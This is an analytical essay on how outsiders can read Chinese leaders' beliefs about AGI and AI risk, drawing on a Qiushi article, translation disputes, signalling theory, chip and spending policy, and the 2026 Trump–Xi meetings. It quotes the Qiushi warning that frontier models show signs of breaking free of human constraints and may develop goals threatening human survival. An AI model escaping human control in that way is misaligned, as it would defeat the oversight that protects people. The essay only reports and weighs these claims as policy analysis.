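| 更令人警惕的是 | Still more alarming |
| 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象 | Frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints |
| 在智能爆发的过程中 | In the course of an intelligence explosion |
| 有可能发展出与人类预期不一致的目标 | AI may develop goals inconsistent with human expectations |
| 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险 | Major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear |

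The writer is more confident about some of these claims than others. The writer says that signs of models breaking free are "already" (已) there, that divergent goals "may" develop, and that a threat to survival "may even" appear. The Chinese text has no "if" before the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't make clear whether the explosion has begun.

Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the term for intelligence explosion, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions to the article. On that reading, Qing Yuan might mean only that AI is spreading and improving very quickly. The context favors the stronger meaning. A paragraph earlier, Qing Yuan describes AI as capable of "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) and writes that advanced agents already show signs of "continual self-evolution" (持续自我进化), so older evaluation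 methods can't predict the limits of what they can do. Whichever translation one prefers, self-improving systems with goals of their own that endanger humanity are the core of the Western argument about AI risk.

It is unclear who Qing Yuan (青原) is. The journal gives no post or institution, which suggests a pen name, perhaps for several people, since Party publications often present institutional views under pen names. The warning might be part of a negotiating position if the Foreign Ministry supplied the draft. If the journal's own staff wrote it, they may simply have picked up the idea from the safety framework that appeared in September. The web page lists an editor, two proofreaders and a reviewer, so the warning probably wasn't included by accident.

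The sentence is part of a larger argument about diplomacy. In part one, Qing Yuan sets out four challenges for global governance. The first is that AI keeps changing, which makes it hard to regulate. The second is that its risks cross borders. The third is that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, figures Qing Yuan attributes to the World Bank. The fourth is that countries disagree about ethics. The danger to survival comes at the end of the passage on cross-border risks, after forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then concludes that no country can manage such risks alone.

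Part two describes the failings of existing governance. Negotiations take years, the United Nations struggles to coordinate competing forums, and "individual countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. In part three, Qing Yuan proposes shared safety technology, help for developing countries and respect for each state's own way of regulating. Countries would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These remedies are much smaller than the danger. Qing Yuan calls for red lines and permanent human control, but not for slower development, a limit on computing power or a ban on self-improving systems.

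One line in part three departs from Xi's framing. In July, Xi placed AI in a series with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Qing Yuan calls for flexible rules because AI is "unlike any existing technology" (不同于任何一项现有技术) and past experience offers no mature model to copy. Analysts look for differences like this, but it is a difference of emphasis, since the article's last paragraph returns to earlier technological revolutions.

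On 27 November the journal's website republished about two-thirds of the article in two pieces, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* on the challenges and *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* on the remedies.

| Part of the original | Main content | Treatment on 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A quotation from Xi and the case for joint governance | Shortened, without the quotation |
| One | Four challenges, including the danger to survival | Complete, in the first piece |
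| Two | Failings of existing governance, including export controls | Absent |
| Three | Xi's four proposals and the remedies | Complete, in the second piece |

The editors could have softened the survival sentence but did not change a character, and this time it appeared in a piece that doesn't quote Xi. This shows that they were comfortable with the sentence eleven days later, after whatever reaction it had caused. It doesn't show much more, because they seem to have cut the article by sections, and a journal repeating itself isn't evidence that other Party bodies have taken up its language. The second piece leaves out the attack on export controls but still contains a line against countries that stretch the idea of national security. The editors may therefore just have wanted one piece on problems and one on solutions, rather than to be tactful after Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on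 19 November.

### Whether the article marks a shift

The case for a shift depends on who had said such things before. In the January interview, People's Daily let a scientist, Zeng Yi, discuss superintelligence. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) appears to be the same conversation in English, published in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry" with a note that the views weren't necessarily the paper's own. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report, translated by Cowhig, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report presented this as foreign news and credited the American outlet Axios. Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks, which appeared three days later, did not mention extinction.

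The *Qiushi* article presents its warning about existential risk as its own, without a disclaimer and without attributing it to a scientist or foreign newspaper. Party members treat the journal as guidance. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger wording about existential risk in a Chinese publication of that rank.

The opposing case is that little in the article was new. The standards committee had written in 2024 about AI that might seek power and compete with people for control. Sheehan (2024) found that the Chinese AI community's views on safety had shifted significantly over the previous two years, and judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic's researchers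 issued their warnings in September 2026. In CNA's summary of the same report, these policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Everything Qing Yuan proposes is compatible with that view.

The warning also suited Beijing. If no country can handle the danger alone, that is a good reason to work through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Beijing promotes, and to oppose export controls. The article appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting, where a reputation for taking AI risk seriously might have helped Xi.

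The leadership is unlikely to have dismissed talk of extinction as American fearmongering, because an editor would then have risked a career by printing a sentence the argument didn't need. But the sentence could have appeared just as easily whether the leaders were seriously afraid, had no settled opinion, or thought the danger was remote but useful to raise in diplomacy. The article is therefore better evidence of what Party writers are now allowed to say than of what Xi thinks.

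Later texts could change that assessment. If a Politburo summary or a speech by Xi mentioned the intelligence explosion, the leadership would have taken up the idea from the journal. If ministries began to require developers to test models for self-improvement before releasing them, the idea would have become policy. If the phrase disappeared from *Qiushi*, that would suggest someone had objected to it.

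### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

Disputes about translation affect the evidence that China's top leaders are ambitious about AI, as well as the evidence that they fear it. In April 2023 they endorsed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which could mean artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) or general-purpose AI (something like better chatbots).

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue for the first reading in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. They say that AGI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized "AGI" in English in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. The word order differs only because Goertzel worried that people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents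 and finds the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Hannas and Chang conclude that both countries are talking about "the same endgame".

The rival reading relies on a People's Daily opinion article published a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. The article referred directly to the meeting and contrasted specialized AI with *tongyong* AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The "Skeptic" in ChinaTalk's debate treats the article as the usual clarification after a big announcement, and points out that it did not discuss AI that could outthink people.

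The contrast with specialized AI is weaker evidence than the Skeptic suggests, because English-speaking researchers also define AGI by contrasting it with narrow AI. The article's description of *tongyong* AI as being in its "early stages" is more useful, because it implies that the technology already existed. In mid-2023, general-purpose language models existed and human-level AI did not. The gloss therefore favors the modest reading, at least for that year. But it comes from a single opinion article, whose author may also have been guessing what the Politburo meant.

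CSET's evidence is broader, but thousands of documents showing how Chinese researchers normally use the term can't establish what a few people drafting a Politburo summary meant by it five months after the release of ChatGPT. Heide notes that translators choose the English term depending on context, and an analyst has to do the same.

Translating *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI is safer in a Chinese text from 2026 than it was in 2023. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the field was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", according to ChinaTalk. "Strong AI" is a much less ambiguous term. In the January 2026 interview on superintelligence, the People's Daily commentator observed that people discuss *tongyong rengong zhineng* with enthusiasm, then turned to superintelligence as a separate subject. The commentator probably thinks of the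 first as a stage on the way to the second, which is close to how Americans use AGI. Even if the translation is right, a text that supports "developing AGI" may be setting a distant goal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even if an analyst has translated a sentence correctly and knows who approved it, the people who approved it may not mean it. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can still be informative, but only to the extent that sender and receiver want similar things.

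In a version of their model, Beijing privately rates the danger from AI between 0 and 1, and Washington considers every value equally likely. Washington wants its level of caution to match the true rating. Beijing wants Washington to be 0.1 more cautious than that, perhaps because a cautious America would slow down. If Washington believed any exact number it heard, Beijing would always add 0.1. Washington would expect this and subtract 0.1, Beijing would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

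Beijing can still report honestly if its messages are less precise. Suppose it reports "low" when its true rating is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Washington responds to each message with the average rating for that message, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When Beijing's rating is exactly 0.3, it wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to misreport.

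With a gap of *b* between what the two sides want, the dividing line lies at 1/2 − 2*b*. As the gap grows, "high" covers more cases and Washington learns less from it. At a gap of 0.25 the line reaches zero, and Beijing would report "high" whatever it believed. The model is very simple, but it suggests that readers should trust a broad official statement that AI is dangerous more than a precise one about how dangerous it is. It also suggests trusting the broad statement less the more Beijing would gain from American restraint.

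Analysts don't know whether Beijing would overstate or understate its views. Overstating its alarm about AI makes China look responsible and puts pressure on American companies to slow down. Overstating its ambition attracts investment and encourages local officials. But Beijing also has a reason to understate its ambition, because Washington might tighten export controls if it concluded that China was racing to AGI. Ding Xuexiang's statement, quoted by ChinaTalk, that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI could come from a government that isn't racing or from one that is racing and hiding it.

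Beijing also has to speak to several audiences at once, which can make its statements more honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public statement can be credible even when the same statement would not be credible in private, because a lie that helps the speaker with one audience may hurt with another. If *Qiushi* exaggerated the danger of AI to influence Washington, Chinese officials might believe the warning and slow the adoption of AI in factories and hospitals that the AI Plus policy calls for. Perhaps that is why Qing Yuan's article shows little urgency about remedies even though it describes the risk as alarming.

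A costly signal is stronger evidence of belief, because a government without the belief would be unlikely to send it. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to send one. A government can sink costs, by spending money or giving something up at once, or tie its hands, by making a promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.

Beijing did not have to commit any resources to publish the *Qiushi* article. The article does constrain Beijing slightly, because Chinese spokespeople will find it harder to dismiss foreign warnings about extinction when critics can quote the Party's own journal. A commitment to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data center would constrain Beijing much more.

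Even when a government accepts a setback to pursue a policy, its motives need interpreting. According to ChinaTalk, Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a license before releasing it to the general public. Beijing accepted that delay soon after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were, which is convincing evidence that the leadership cared about control. But the regulators were mostly concerned with what a chatbot might tell the public, so the delay is little evidence of whether anyone feared a chatbot that disobeyed its makers.

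### A wartime test of the method

The best-known test of this kind of reading comes from the Second World War, when analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission monitored German broadcasts and tried to infer what Nazi leaders knew, expected and planned. Alexander George, one of the analysts, later compared their inferences with captured German records. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), he found that a large majority of the inferences he could check were correct.

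George also reconstructed the analysts' reasoning, which usually went from words to beliefs in two steps. They first asked what a propagandist was trying to achieve with a particular line, and then what the leadership must have expected for that aim to make sense. In late 1943, for example, British analysts concluded that Joseph Goebbels's threats of retaliation against Britain were real, because a careful propagandist wouldn't raise hopes at home for a weapon that didn't exist. The V-1 flying bombs followed in June 1944. George found that a single new theme, or the sudden absence of an old one, could be more revealing than how often a word appeared.

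The same reasoning is useful for reading *Qiushi*, but it is unlikely to succeed as often. The wartime analysts had new broadcasts every day from a propaganda machine under tight central direction. Many of their inferences concerned military events that would happen, or fail to happen, within weeks, so they could learn from their mistakes. An analyst who infers that Xi expects AGI by 2030 gets no such correction, and Xi may not have a definite belief about it.

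George's sample is also biased, because he could only score inferences for which documents survived, and those were more likely to involve concrete plans than vague expectations. China's archives on AI are closed and may stay closed for decades, so nobody can currently calculate how often readings of Chinese AI texts are right.

### Counting documents and reading silences

Computers can process far more documents than any analyst, but so far they measure changes in policy better than beliefs. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, by Chang and colleagues, classifies pairs of Chinese policy directives by whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows, or reverses the earlier one's policy, or concerns something else. Experts labeled 1,000 pairs, and the team trained a small language model on those labels and applied it to AI directives from 1980 to 2024.

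Among AI directives from the Xi era, the model identified 1,147 that broadened an earlier policy and 86 that narrowed one. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, it identified 36 that broadened a policy and 10 that narrowed one. All 18 reversals came under Xi. Policy changed direction in 9.7 percent of national pairs, compared with 1.6 percent of provincial pairs. Provinces mostly continued what they had been told to do, though the rate of change was 15.5 percent in Anhui and only 0.5 percent in Jilin. This supports the practice of reading central texts for new ideas and provincial texts for signs of compliance.

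Chang and colleagues also conclude that China's AI policy has not tightened steadily, contrary to what Western media often suggest. Their labels make that hard to establish, because the category for broadening includes more obligations and stricter requirements as well as wider coverage and more resources. A new subsidy and a new licensing rule could therefore both count as broadening. The 1,147 cases show an increasingly active state, but not how much of the activity was promotion and how much was control.

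The task was hard for people too, and two experts labeling the same pairs scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The trained model scored about the same, while leading commercial models without special training scored below 0.3. Both experts labeled 20 related pairs as continuing, broadening or narrowing a policy, but they chose the same one of those three labels for only 7. The corpus excludes secret and internal Party documents, and the AI results end before official language changed in 2025 and 2026. The method can show that Beijing changed a policy but not necessarily why, since a leader who has become convinced that AGI is near might issue the same directive as one who simply wants growth.

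Analysts can also measure Chinese coverage of a single foreign text. *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, is a natural choice because its argument is so specific. From Chinese articles about it, an analyst can learn that the idea was available in Chinese, which outlets thought it worth printing, and whether they treated it as forecast, fiction or marketing, but not whether any senior official read it or found it persuasive. Heavy coverage might only reflect the taste of technology journalists, and light coverage might reflect caution among editors.

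Censorship makes such silences harder to interpret, but it is also evidence. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities, which went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026). Liu predicted that AI would probably match him at his specialized programming within six months or a year. He also suggested that AI might lead society toward communism, but broke off there, saying he was worried about the censors, so he evidently thought communism was a riskier subject than superhuman AI.

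Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) and found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Predictions about superintelligence don't usually lead to protests. Their survival online shows that censors consider them harmless to public order, but it is almost no evidence of whether the leadership believes them. Posts about mass layoffs caused by AI are more likely to test the censors' tolerance, and a sudden effort to remove them would be better evidence of what worries Beijing.

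## What spending, chip policy and diplomacy show

Money and chips used for AI can't be used for something else, so how Beijing uses them may be better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably gather its chips into a few very large clusters, buy foreign chips while it could, keep its best models at home and treat talks with Washington as urgent. Beijing has done some of this, but mostly in ways that a government with modest expectations for AI might also have chosen.

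### State money and company money

Chinese AI budgets are hard to add up because official announcements combine grants, loans and private investment. ChinaTalk collected most of the Chinese figures below in early 2025. The Financial Times reported the spending plan of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, in December 2025, and The Next Web gave the American total for 2026.

| Spender | State or company | Amount | Purpose |
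|---|---|---|---|
| Central government's "AI megaproject" | State | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Bank of China | State | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials |
| National chip fund, third round | State | $47 billion | Domestic chip manufacturing |
| Alibaba | Company | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | Cloud and AI hardware |
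| ByteDance | Company | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026 | Capital spending, much of it on AI |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple | Company | More than $650 billion in 2026 | AI infrastructure |

Alibaba and ByteDance together plan to spend about $40 billion a year, roughly a sixteenth of the American total. Tencent and others also spend heavily, so the gap between the two countries is smaller than that, but still very large.

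The Bank of China's trillion yuan is a smaller commitment than it sounds, because it includes loans, bonds and leasing that companies must repay, as well as equity and insurance, and because the bank would have lent some of the money anyway. The "Skeptic" in ChinaTalk's debate adds that Chinese state banks avoid risk and prefer mature technologies. The "Believer" replies that the bank's chairman named computing centers in China's eight designated AI hubs as a priority, and that every major ministry attended the launch.

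Even so, $28 billion a year would buy a lot of computing power. A cluster of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips costs roughly $4 billion, so the program could in principle have paid for several each year. Microsoft's $14 billion investment in OpenAI is half that annual sum. Over the same period, Moonshot raised $1 billion from Alibaba, and DeepSeek's chief executive complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. If the leadership had thought these laboratories were a few years from AGI, it could have covered their funding shortfall cheaply. State-led funds did invest in Zhipu in March 2025, but the amount left it far behind its American rivals.

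The industry ministry's call for AGI projects was similarly modest, with a goal of 1,024-chip centers by 2025. Nvidia researchers had calculated in 2021 that 1,024 of the company's A100 chips could train a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 34 days. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the ministry was aiming for the means to reproduce an American model that would be five years old by the 2025 deadline.

The lack of a large state AGI project is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders don't expect AGI, because the US government also leaves companies to build frontier models. Leaders who did expect it might do the same and focus on removing obstacles. The biggest obstacle for Chinese labs is getting enough chips, so Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of its expectations than its research budget is.

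### State AGI institutes and Wuhan

The Chinese state pays for research into human-level AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the fullest case that this research is central to the state's plans. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which is much less ambiguous than the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* on its own.

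Local programs followed, including a three-year plan for general AI in Anhui Province. Anhui also co-hosted a competition for more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they moved to the province. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software center in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai invited work on five subfields of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

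Johnson argues that frontier research and the spread of applications are inseparable parts of one Chinese strategy. In this view, applications bring in revenue and political legitimacy, while research gives China control of general intelligence. If so, analysts who call Beijing "application-first" are mistaking one part of the strategy for all of it.

Almost any budget would fit this account, because if factory robots and hospital software count as part of the pursuit of AGI, spending on them can't be evidence against that pursuit. Johnson describes the AI Plus policy as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although the policy's headline targets are for adoption. Johnson did predict in October 2025 that Beijing would set more specific targets for computing power, model capability and agents, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 partly bears out this prediction. According to *Inside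 China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the plan has a full chapter on computing power, and its drafters wanted to explore AGI and very large clusters.

Wuhan is the best-documented example of how applications and AGI research might be the same thing. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes two projects in one of the city's development zones. In 2021 Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a general AI platform to serve the city's industry. The following year Peking University opened an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

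The simulator is a virtual society of millions of artificial people, which its developers supply with data on individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies before adopting them, get early warnings and monitor the movement of people through the city. Zhu's team also sees it as a route to AGI. Developers first give an AI system a set of values, including the Party's. The system then acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from the results how to run services better. As the services improve, they are used more widely, and the system learns more from that use.

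If this theory is correct, analysts who look for huge clusters are looking for the wrong thing. BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and a lab that follows it might need far fewer chips than OpenAI. A government that believed in this approach could spend on city services and consider it AGI research.

Wuhan's computing capacity is modest, though. Its AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second) in September 2024. If that figure refers to the number format usually used in AI training, it equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the American standard of 2023. Citywide capacity was expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s, spread over several networks. Hannas and colleagues call this the highest concentration of any Chinese city, but a single American cluster of 100,000 H100s has more than three times as much capacity.

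Hannas and colleagues treat AGI as a goal of both the national government and the institutes. They have good evidence for the institutes, including mission statements. Those statements are weaker evidence of the Politburo's goals, since scientists tend to describe their work in terms that attract grants. The National Natural Science Foundation of China did include simulations of this kind in its 2025 guide to AGI research, which shows national approval, but a research council can support a speculative idea without the leadership expecting it to work.

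The opposing view is that most of the money goes to applications because Beijing wants applications. ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, since the leadership treated AI as one priority among many and had made no central push for AGI. VandeHei similarly described officials in September 2026 as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is 19 percent and domestic demand is weak. A government with those problems would pay for robots and automation regardless of what it expected from AGI.

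### Too few chips or too little belief

According to ChinaTalk, nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips in early 2025. The Believer blames US export controls and says China would have built the clusters if it had had the chips. The Skeptic points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten such clusters, but they went to many small data centers, and a lot of them stood idle. The Skeptic blames a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips.

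The million chips don't quite prove the Skeptic's point. Some were weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls, and others came from Huawei and smaller Chinese makers. Training one model on chips from different makers is difficult. Many of the chips also belonged to companies that needed them to serve customers. The idle chips are stronger evidence for the Skeptic, because a leadership convinced that AGI was close could have ordered state-owned telecom companies and local governments to pool theirs, and it apparently hadn't done so.

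A government that wants giant clusters but lacks chips will subsidize domestic chipmakers, encourage efficient training methods and emphasize practical uses of the models it has. One that doesn't care about giant clusters might well do the same for the sake of growth and independence from American suppliers, so outsiders can't easily tell the two apart by these policies.

A shortage of chips can also change what Chinese officials believe. If they can't match American computing power, they have good reason to praise efficiency and applications, and after a few years of doing so they may sincerely think that scale matters less than Americans suppose. In that case, lifting the export controls wouldn't immediately produce a race, because the officials would first have to change their minds.

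One way to separate the explanations is to look at resources that export controls don't restrict, such as electricity. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. This is weak evidence about AGI, because factories and electric cars need the power anyway. A better test is what Beijing does with chips when the shortage eases.

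### Why China bought so few H200s

Washington offered a way to ease the shortage by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip but better than any China could legally buy before. Around the time of the May 2026 summit, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing had urged companies to prioritize domestic chips, according to Asia Times. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

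This looks like strong evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon, but how strong depends on when a government expects AGI to arrive. As a hypothetical example, suppose imports would give China 100 units of new computing power every year but leave domestic chipmakers without customers. Without imports, domestic chipmakers would supply 40 units in the first year and increase their output by half each year.

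| Year | Running total with imports | Running total with domestic chips only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 190 |
| 4 | 400 | 325 |
| 5 | 500 | 528 |

A government would import American chips if it expected the decisive advances in year three, but refuse them if it expected those advances in year six. The threat of new American restrictions strengthens the case for refusing. If Washington stopped sales after two years and domestic makers then had to start from 40 units, refusing would leave China better off from year four.

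A government in a hurry could also do both, by letting a few leading laboratories import H200s and making everyone else buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had delivered none by May, which suggests that Beijing hadn't made even this exception. So the refusal counts against the idea that Beijing both expects AGI in two or three years and thinks domestic computing power will decide who builds it. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing expects AGI by 2035.

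Beijing's decision to discourage chip imports has other possible explanations. Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centers, so the leading laboratories may have lost little. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this access, which suggests that the access mattered. Beijing may also have feared hidden functions in American chips, or hoped to be offered something better if it refused the H200. Or China's leaders might have been too poorly informed to realize what the laboratories were giving up.

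The decision was only partly Beijing's. The American terms gave Washington 25 percent of the sales revenue, and in May MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) attributed the uncertainty over H200 sales to shifting export controls and regulation. Bessent also had a reason to emphasize weak Chinese demand, since he was defending the administration's chip policy in the same interview.

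The $47 billion chip fund is also doubtful evidence that China is racing to AGI. A country in that race would want its own chips under export controls, but China also needs chips for cars, phones and missiles, and it launched its first such fund in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT.

### Limits on exporting models

Beijing has reportedly considered limiting exports of China's most advanced AI models, and it has the legal means to do so. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies subject to export restrictions, which gave it a veto over the sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with export rules.

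Restrictions on sharing AI technology don't by themselves show that the Chinese government expects AGI soon. A government with that expectation would want to stop rivals from copying its best work, but Beijing restricted TikTok's algorithm without needing to believe it would lead to superintelligence. Officials may want to protect a commercial secret or have something to trade for looser chip controls. They may also worry about misuse, as Z.ai did when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills.

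Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download the weights, and nobody can recall them once they are online. To limit exports effectively, Beijing would have to tell its companies to stop publishing weights. Those companies would then lose users abroad. Five of the six most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter are Chinese, according to VandeHei. Xi would also have to explain the change to the developing countries that he urged in July to use open-source AI.

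Beijing has so far allowed Chinese labs to publish their models. This is only weak evidence that it isn't worried about losing a decisive secret, since a country about six months behind can gain users by publishing while revealing little to the leader. An enforced ban would be stronger evidence of concern than reports that one was discussed, especially if it covered models that are good at AI research but not those that are merely popular.

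### What the military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices of many of its purchases, and CSET has used them to study what the PLA wants from AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 for *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) and identified 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, mostly for practical uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and the prediction of equipment failures.

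In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organizations won contracts, including many private companies and universities outside the traditional defense industry. The two studies used different samples, so the larger number doesn't measure growth. The awards do show that the PLA was buying many things from many suppliers, which resembles AI Plus more than a Manhattan Project.

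The PLA also adopts new general-purpose models quickly. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, whose best-known model had come out only in January. Officers who write such tenders must know roughly what language models can do. But the tenders don't show that these officers expect AGI, since an army might buy a language model just to summarize reports. The Pentagon also gave four American frontier companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

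Public procurement notices also can't rule out a secret AGI program, because the PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases out of them. The chips and power supply for such a program would be harder to hide, though, if it relied on large-scale training.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December. AI safety came up at all three meetings, but the two governments described the results differently.

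After the May meeting, MLex reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, while The Next Web treated Trump's remarks on the subject as more procedural than substantive. In September the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials are an unusual choice to discuss the loss of human control over AI. But the arrangement may reflect the American government's approach as much as the Chinese government's, since Bessent, who led on the subject for Washington, runs the Treasury.

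The state visit that followed led to a disagreement about terminology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) and a report from the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) give the Chinese accounts of the September results.

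In the comparison below, the American account of the November meeting comes from Bessent and from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account comes from the official record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | American or press account | Chinese account |
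|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders will use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice of term |
| Talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An "AI dialogue" (人工智能对话) on risks and benefits |
| Serious incidents (September) | A channel for reporting them | The same |
| Guardrails (November) | Agreement on "minimum guardrails" | No mention |
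| Military AI (November) | Humans must take part in major military decisions | No mention, though Xi wants AI always under human control |

Beijing's polite, noncommittal reply about "super intelligence" is very little evidence of what it expects from AI. In Chinese, the spokesperson called the term the American side's *tifa* (formulation), treating it as Washington's wording rather than a shared term. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the two sides could discuss it further. A government might have answered this way if it thought superintelligence was a fantasy, or if it took the idea seriously but saw no reason to adopt Trump's label, which American agencies now apply to ordinary AI.

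The guardrails are harder to interpret. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but that he didn't explain what it meant. The Chinese record has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination against safety risks and for permanent human control. It includes no remark on AI by Trump.

Chinese records of such meetings mostly set out Xi's own position, so the omission doesn't prove that no agreement existed. But the same record reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, so its drafters could have mentioned the guardrails too. Perhaps the agreement was too vague to record, or Trump described the conversation as a deal and Xi didn't see it as one.

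The one concrete rule Bessent described would require a human to be involved before any major military operation. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this rule would extend that understanding. But Beijing could want the rule without believing in AGI, because ordinary software makes mistakes and the Party doesn't want to give up command of its army.

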